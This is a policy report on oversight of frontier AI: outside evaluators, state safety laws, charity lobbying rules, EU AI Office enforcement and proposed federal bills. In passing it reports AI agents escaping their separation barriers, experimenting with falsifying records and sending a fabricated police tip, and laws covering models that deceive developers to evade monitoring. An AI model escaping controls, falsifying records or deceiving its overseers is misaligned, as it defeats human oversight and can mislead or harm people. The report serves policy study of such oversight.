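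Supporters of taking part reply that the companies will hire somebody by December 31 regardless. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, and if METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused, the work would go to firms with less expertise or closer commercial ties. Few readers could tell those firms' reports from ones by the three organizations.

The reply is persuasive only if better evaluators get better terms than a weaker firm would accept. METR's agreement with Anthropic meets this condition, because a less determined evaluator would probably have accepted approval rights. The public and lawmakers could learn things from METR's reports that they would not otherwise learn. Transluce's first project with OpenAI is harder to defend this way. Transluce's experts may find problems that others would miss, and OpenAI can fix them, but the public will not learn what the experts found in models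 used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire's work is closer to a service for OpenAI's researchers, so OpenAI should not present it as outside oversight.

The October talks suggest that evaluators have some bargaining power. In less than two weeks, Anthropic went from seeking editorial control to giving up its veto over METR, soon after the open letter and while the dispute was reaching the press. It is uncertain why Anthropic changed its position, but a company that wants a credible auditor has to make some concessions.

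A nonprofit that takes part should use that power, and it should object publicly when a company presents a narrow test as an audit. Before it starts, it should decide which restrictions would make it leave and tell its funders, so they can promise to replace the lost income if it leaves.

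## Backing state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but they could legally break that promise. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement the first of its kind in the United States. California and New York have similar laws without an audit requirement. All three states define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so state law covers loss of control, which is not among the American center's listed duties.

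### What the five laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 takes effect in stages during 2027 and 2028. In September 2026, California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

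| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Auditors that seek state recognition | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law |
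| Disclosure | Safety framework; a report on each new model; summaries of internal risks, sent to the state | Same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Same, plus a disclosure statement from 2027 | Yearly report on methods, funding and governance | Registration details, which the state publishes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | None, but the public can report an auditor's misconduct |
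| Audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Optional; the state sets criteria for auditors by 2028 | Only registered auditors from 2029 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Loss of state recognition | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

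The 10²⁶ figure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a handful of models exceed it, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each law covers any developer whose models people in that state can use, wherever the developer is based.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A company that departs from its own framework can be fined, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Companies' earlier safety policies carried no such penalty. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is harder to violate.

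Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A state could learn of a danger from these summaries well before a model reaches the public. California lets a company set another "reasonable" schedule, but New York's office must agree to any change, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

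The three states' incident rules share a definition of a "critical safety incident" that is narrower than it looks. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

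The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case under this definition. No published account mentions an injury, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on the rule about deception. The agents got around the barriers meant to separate them, and some experimented with falsifying records. OpenAI could still argue that none of this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police would be even harder to fit into the definition. A nonprofit could therefore press for a wider definition. New York's office must recommend any needed changes to the act in yearly reports starting in 2028.

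Members of the public can also report incidents, so a researcher who discovers a breakout does not have to wait for the company to report it. Officials must review developers' reports but are not required to review those from the public. All three states keep incident reports out of public records. California's emergency services office will publish yearly summaries, without names, starting January 1, 2027.

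Illinois' audit provision is the strongest in the five laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, an auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

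The auditor checks only whether the company has made its disclosures and followed its framework, so a company whose framework handles an important danger badly could still pass.

Fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Illinois also gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A nonprofit that spots a violation therefore has to persuade the state's lawyers to act.

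California's two newer laws concern the quality of auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise the state recognizes. Developers don't have to hire one, but a company might do so because a court can consider the audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sues the company over harm from its AI. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to be on a public registry. Until then, a nonprofit's private register of audits would have no official equivalent in California.

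### How nonprofits helped win the laws, and what lawmakers cut

An outside group can formally sponsor a bill in California, which usually means proposing the idea, helping to draft the bill and organizing support. The California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Encode began as a student group, and the Secure AI Project works on AI safety legislation. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill.

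Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The sponsors of SB 53 gave up these requirements, the most demanding in the earlier bill, and won enforceable disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. That protection covers employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator.

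New York's RAISE Act was weakened considerably after the legislature passed it. Lawmakers approved the bill in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only on the condition that they amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

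The original act would also have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would have banned them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban.

Some of the changes weakened the law, but the amendment also broadened its definition of critical harm. The threshold was previously 100 deaths, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and is now more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

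Lawmakers also narrowed SB 813, which was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. The January 2026 version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for auditors to apply, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They later dropped the commission and gave an existing agency the smaller job of setting criteria for auditors. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework".

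AB 1405 was also weakened before it became law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* includes an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it. In the final law, the ban applies only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

Much of the bargaining over these bills happened when a governor was deciding whether to sign. In New York, it continued for nine months after the legislature voted. Nonprofits that spend their whole budget on winning the vote may have nobody left to defend the bill afterward, so funders should pay for advocacy until the final text is law.

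### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Asking a legislator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, and federal tax law limits how much of it a charity can do, including at the state level. Under section 501(c)(3), a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a "substantial part" of its activities. That phrase is vague, so cautious charities may do less than the law allows. Most charities other than churches and private foundations can avoid the problem by filing a short form to choose a fixed scale of spending limits under section 501(h). The table below shows the scale and what it allows a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable work.

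| Part of yearly spending | Share the charity may spend on lobbying | Allowance for a $5 million charity |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill, so the limit in the example is $100,000. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily across four years.

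Much useful work does not count as lobbying. A charity can publish a balanced study of a bill, answer a legislative committee's written request for advice, or comment on an agency's draft rules without using its lobbying allowance. Helping California's agency write its criteria for auditors does not count either. The law requires that agency to hold working groups with AI safety experts, so a charity with no lobbying budget can still influence how SB 813 works.

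Private foundations face stricter rules. A steep tax effectively stops them from lobbying, but they can give general support to charities that lobby as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying. Some funders take positions openly. Omidyar Network (2026), which combines philanthropy and investment, wrote to AB 1405's author in June to support that bill and SB 813. A private foundation would normally have to avoid paying for such a letter.

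Donors who want to do more can give to a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit and support candidates as long as elections are not its main purpose. Donors cannot deduct these gifts as charitable contributions, but they may accept this because a charity may not support or oppose candidates at all. Donors who mainly want to influence elections can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

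A policy group can use a charity for research and a separate social welfare organization for campaigns. It has to keep the two organizations' money and staff time separate, which adds legal and accounting costs. For a group that wants to back one bill every few years, the charity's own lobbying allowance may be enough.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC had spent $28.4 million by October 16, 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. The PAC had reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation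 after OpenAI's staff objected. But the PAC and its affiliates still had more than $20 million.

Newer committees were spending on the other side. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and on October 15 it announced $1.65 million in new donations. By October 13, Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, the author of SB 53.

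Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future, but their figures do not show that it had done so. The $1.2 million, $4 million and $3 million add up to $8.2 million, less than a third of Leading the Future's total, though that leaves out Public First's earlier gifts and possibly other groups.

Leading the Future spent the same amount, $8.2 million, against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If the aim was to elect someone friendlier to the industry, it apparently failed. The spending could still discourage state legislators from sponsoring similar bills if they do not want to face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Nonprofits can offer them research and public support,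 but the $5 million charity in the example could not legally spend anything on their reelection.

Some of the safety side's money comes from Anthropic and from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that the laws regulate. Opponents can claim that these donors want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The $500 million revenue threshold is a good answer for now, because most duties in the three states fall only on the largest companies.

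### Will the laws survive preemption?

A single federal preemption law could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency might use contract terms to relieve a developer of some duties. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the White House issued an order in late 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP.

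The latest proposal to preempt state AI laws followed two failed attempts in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. The latest proposal was harder to oppose because it also contained federal safety rules.

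Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, as a draft for public comment. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that names the laws at risk. The draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI content. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, so nonprofits should assume that the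 state versions would stop applying. SB 813 and AB 1405 became law after the draft appeared. Because these two laws concern auditors, a court might decide that they do not regulate model development.

The case for accepting the trade is stronger than it was in 2025. The federal rules would apply nationwide and closely resemble the state laws, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers would face independent audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois and none in the other two states. Fines could reach $1 million a day, whereas New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million in total. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, according to Trahan's office.

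Opponents of preemption say states would lose the power to respond to new dangers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption clause. He argued that existing state laws on issues such as child safety do far more for Americans than the proposal would.

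His argument carries less weight for a group concerned only with catastrophe, because the state laws it would lose to preemption are mostly about disclosure. AB 2013 is an exception that matters to such a group, since training data influences what a model knows about weapons. Supporting preemption may also make unions and consumer advocates, who rejected the draft within hours, less willing to help with the next safety bill.

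The three-year limit is only partly reassuring. If the clause took effect in January 2027, it would lapse in January 2030, and the state laws could then apply again because Congress would have suspended them, not repealed them. But the suspension would have covered the first two years of Illinois' audits, and a later Congress could extend it. Three years is also a long time to stop states from regulating how companies build models, because AI is progressing rapidly.

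Most importantly, the federal duties should be working before the state ones disappear. The draft is worth supporting if preemption begins only after developers have submitted their first federal audits and ends automatically if Congress repeals the duties or an agency stops enforcing them. State attorneys general should also keep an independent right to sue. Without these protections, an administration hostile to regulation could leave the companies with neither state nor federal oversight. A moratorium without federal rules, like the one the Senate rejected, would offer safety groups nothing in return for losing the state laws.

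Passing more state laws can help even if Congress later overrides them. The House draft borrowed much of its design from state laws, which suggests that a well-tested state rule can become the starting point for a federal one. Uniform thresholds also weaken the industry's complaint that it faces 50 conflicting sets of rules. Before seeking new duties in a fourth state, nonprofits could ask California and New York to adopt Illinois' audit requirement.

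### What states can do without Washington

States can make companies disclose their plans, report incidents, hire auditors and pay fines. They do not need a company's consent, whereas AISI and the American center need it for their tests. State attorneys general have also been willing to sue AI companies, as eight of them did in October 2026 over claims that OpenAI's ChatGPT harms minors, although they used consumer protection law.

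Enforcement will depend on money and staff. New York charges large developers fees to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50, and Illinois also charges developers fees. These fees make the new offices less dependent on yearly state budgets. A philanthropy could pay a nonprofit to compare the companies' frameworks and point out missing or vague commitments. An attorney general would then have a list of possible violations to investigate, and legislators would know which requirements to tighten.

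States cannot easily replace federal testing of models for weapons risks because, like independent evaluators, they cannot clear their staff to see the classified information it relies on. None of the three developer laws creates a state laboratory to test models. A state can require a company to publish a summary of its tests for biological weapons risks, but state officials would struggle to judge whether those tests were good enough.

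The state laws offer a way to give federal guidance legal force. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document breaks state law if it fails to meet those standards. The federal agencies' October guidance on control incidents is voluntary, but a future version with strict enough reporting standards could become enforceable this way. Nonprofits could help the American center write stricter reporting standards and then ask California to designate them.

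## Backing the European AI Office and other foreign bodies

Congress could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it has no power over the European Union's AI Act. The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must address several "systemic" risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among them, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

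### What the Commission has done since August 2

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to their models for its own tests, and tell them to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. By December 4 the Commission had publicly used only its power to demand documents and had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

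The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The news site Arab48 reported that some of the recipients were Chinese. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself if a reply is inadequate.

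In October the Commission turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent "requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

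Proceedings would test the scope of the AI Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around it by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

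That argument looks stronger for models already on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased model, but a small share ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, Europe can regulate AI products but not the laboratories where this year's worst incidents began.

### A European contract for FAR.AI

The AI Office needs outside help. It had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million in six lots, five of them on particular risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the work as helping the Office monitor compliance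 and assess models. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €2 million for the lot on cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for the lots on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. As FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, describes it, the work lasts three years and has four parts:

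1. Hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how AI could help someone build a weapon, and at what point a model becomes too dangerous.
2. Combine existing tests into a common framework and standardize how evaluators report their results.
3. Test models by trying to get dangerous help out of them.
4. Brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. Three subcontractors contribute threat analysis and software. SecureBio (2026) will supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests to fill gaps in coverage, and measure how well human experts perform so the Commission can compare models with them.

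If the award matched the tender, it provides €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year. Split evenly among six organizations, that is €100,000 each a year, enough for perhaps one researcher. Philanthropies could pay for more staff, or cover the cost of preparing a bid that may fail, since small nonprofits may not have anyone who can spend weeks on procurement forms.

Almost all government institutes and AI developers rely on the same few experts. SecureBio, for example, has won a contract from the American center and also assesses weapons risks for Anthropic. If the AI Office examines an Anthropic model for these risks, it should ask someone other than SecureBio to judge the results.

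### Expert panels, codes and borrowed staff

An expert can also advise the Office without a contract. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Eleven, including two Americans, are nationals of countries outside the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Several panel members, including Hjalmar Wijk of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, come from organizations that test frontier models.

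On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and self-improving AI. Members can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Officials in London and Washington don't have to answer outside experts that quickly.

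Members cannot work for a model developer or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. It is unclear how the ban applies to someone whose employer works with a developer, as METR and Apollo do. Gleave's nonprofit also has a contract with the office he advises. Members must sign a confidentiality declaration, so if a nonprofit's main researcher joins, she may be less free to write about what she learns.

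Outsiders had more influence over the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with interested groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show they comply with the law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The consultancy Technopolis Group helped the Office prepare the code and later won the tender's lot on sociotechnical risks, so this kind of work can lead to a contract.

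The next chance to influence the AI Office is its online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, published on November 27, the European Commission asks what access evaluators should have to models that a company uses only internally, who should grade evaluators, and when a company may redact a report. It will choose participants based on written proposals. Evaluators who signed September's open letter on minimum conditions should take part, because the Office could come to expect every company to meet a condition that companies now negotiate away.

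Lending staff is harder because the Commission usually borrows "seconded national experts" from governments, which keep paying their salaries. It can make exceptions for universities and nonprofit research bodies, but a group that campaigns on the AI Act would be an awkward lender. It may be easier for an expert to take a job at the Office, as Alessandro Abate did when he left Oxford's computer science department to become its Lead Scientific Adviser. A funder could help by paying a nonprofit to hold the person's old job open.

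Under rules in force since August 10, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the developer must provide access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Unlike METR or Apollo, these experts would not need the company's permission, but they would work for the Commission and could not expect to publish their findings.

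### The international network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

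The original mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called for "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" and for sharing research on risks. The network's new name reflects a narrower interest in methods. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the emphasis as rigorous and comparable evaluation of both capabilities and risks. The British announcement covered capabilities, public trust and adoption but did not mention risks.

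This change does little harm to a nonprofit that designs tests. Members have published the results of joint exercises, including one in 2025 in which several institutes tested AI agents in different languages. The institutes were mainly looking for weaknesses in the testing methods and did not rank the models. They need this work because a government cannot rely on another's results if the two would score the same model differently. But the network has no authority over developers, and its members do not always cooperate. In September, for example, the White House tried to delay AISI's access to new models.

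### Canada's smaller institute

A modest grant would matter more in Canada. Its institute opened in November 2024 with CA$50 million for five years and works with CIFAR, a research charity, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. A CA$500,000 research partnership would equal 5% of the institute's average annual budget, but about half a percent of AISI's budget before its October increase. A donor could fund the work through CIFAR without giving money to a government department.

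Canada also has researchers whom other governments already pay. According to Find a Tender (2025), the British register of public contracts, Britain gave Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report. A grant in Canada pays for research and training, but it would not get anyone access to an unreleased American model.

### Is a second jurisdiction good insurance?

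Supporters of European regulation argue that American companies have to accept European rules because they want European customers, and that if one government loses interest in AI safety, another can carry on. The past few months support both arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's requests, and the AI Office was using its new powers while the American center had stopped publishing reports.

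A company can, however, keep a dangerous model off the European market while still selling its other models there, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to models used only inside companies. American state laws cover internal use, so the states may learn of a danger from such models before European regulators do.

Backing European regulators is also less useful as insurance if American pressure can weaken their enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that the US and the EU each have a 30% chance of giving up serious oversight in the next five years. If the two are independent, the chance that both give up is 9%. If Europe's chance rises to 60% once Washington has given up, the chance that both give up doubles to 18%. Washington is already applying pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and one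 of the American center's duties is to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tensions.

European politics could weaken enforcement even without American pressure. This year the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, but it shows that lawmakers are willing to reopen the act. Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic despite American objections would be good evidence that the Commission can withstand political pressure. If it has not done so by the end of January, funders should be more cautious.

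### Giving money across borders

Giving money directly to the AI Office is rarely the best way to help it. EU institutions can accept donations, but Parliament and the member states must approve a gift of €50,000 or more if the costs of accepting it exceed 10% of its value. EU officials also need permission to accept outside payments. Anything that looks like a donor paying regulators' salaries would damage the Office's reputation, especially if the donor's fortune came from a technology company that the Commission regulates.

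Grants to foreign nonprofits are simpler, but an American private foundation usually has to establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US charity or monitor how it spends the money. Restrictions on paying for lobbying also apply abroad. A foundation can pay for a study of how well companies follow the Code of Practice, but it should take legal advice before funding a campaign to change the AI Act.

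Suspicion of outside influence is harder to manage than the paperwork. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, faced it in Washington in 2023, when the press reported that its money was supporting AI advisers in congressional offices. An American donor in Brussels can expect similar questions from companies under investigation and from politicians who dislike foreign money in European lawmaking. Grantees should name their donors in every submission to the AI Office. European funders could also share the cost, which would make it harder to dismiss an evaluator's findings as an American campaign.

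## Pressing Congress to give the American center a mandate in law

The European AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI because a law gives the Commission that power. The American center has no such law behind it. Congress pays for it, but its duties come from a statement that the Commerce Secretary issued in June 2025, and a later Secretary could replace them with another statement. Nonprofits could ask Congress to restore the center's mandate, which might mean any of three things:

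- Writing the center into law as it stands would protect its existence and its present duties.
- Adding loss of control to those duties would oblige its staff to study models that act against their operators' intentions.
- Giving the government power over new models would let officials examine them without the developer's consent and sometimes hold them back.

Four bills from 2026 pursue these aims. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test for each, because most of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an unreleased model and the company took a week to find out.

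### Writing the center into law as it stands

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, with a director in place within three months. The existing center already has most of the duties the amendment lists, such as voluntary testing for cyber and weapons risks.

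The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, take part in any White House process on AI policy, and exchange staff with foreign institutes such as AISI. This would give the center's dealings with the White House a legal basis, whereas staff now report there informally.

The bill gives the director no power to regulate. It says he "may" release an evaluation, which leaves the choice to him, and he needs a company's consent to make public anything the company supplied. In August, members of Congress asked why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. If they asked again under this bill, the director could answer that the law lets him decide. The Commerce Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing, but not on the results of particular tests. Changing "may" to "shall", at least for an unclassified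 summary of each evaluation, would fix the bill's worst weakness.

The bill does not list loss of control among the duties. The director could evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", and so could choose whether to study the subject. The bill would have changed nothing in July, because it would not have required OpenAI to tell the center about the break-in.

One clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities. This should make companies more candid with the center's testers, but if read broadly, it might also let a developer weaken a case under California or Illinois law by giving the center the facts before the state obtains them. Nonprofits could ask Congress to add a sentence confirming that states may use any information they obtain themselves.

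### Adding duties on self-improving AI

None of the four bills simply adds loss of control to the center's list of duties. The nearest is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced in late August. MeriTalk describes three new tasks for the center:

1. Track how well AI systems can carry out AI research and development on their own.
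2. Test this ability directly in every evaluation before a model's release.
3. Ask developers for internal figures on how much of their AI development work goes ahead without human review, and how they arrived at those figures.

A model that can do AI research unaided could bring loss of control closer even if it obeys instructions, because companies might develop new models faster than people could check them, as AISI's directors warned in November. The figures on unreviewed work may be the most useful part, since they would show how far a company has already stopped supervising its own systems. But a test of research ability wouldn't show whether a model would attack another company during an exercise.

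Harrigan's office emphasized that participation would stay voluntary. A developer that disliked the new questions could decline to answer or leave the testing program, so the center might end up with the best information about the companies it is least worried about.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Under their June discussion draft, the center would have licensed private verifiers and received incident reports, with $100 million a year for three years and the right to charge fees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. They then split the draft into 11 bills by committee jurisdiction. The bills assigned the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and H.R. 9363 kept the center as a voluntary testing body.

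The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties, and each higher tier adds to the one below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the bill's thresholds and duties.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
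| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor yearly; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Keep a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

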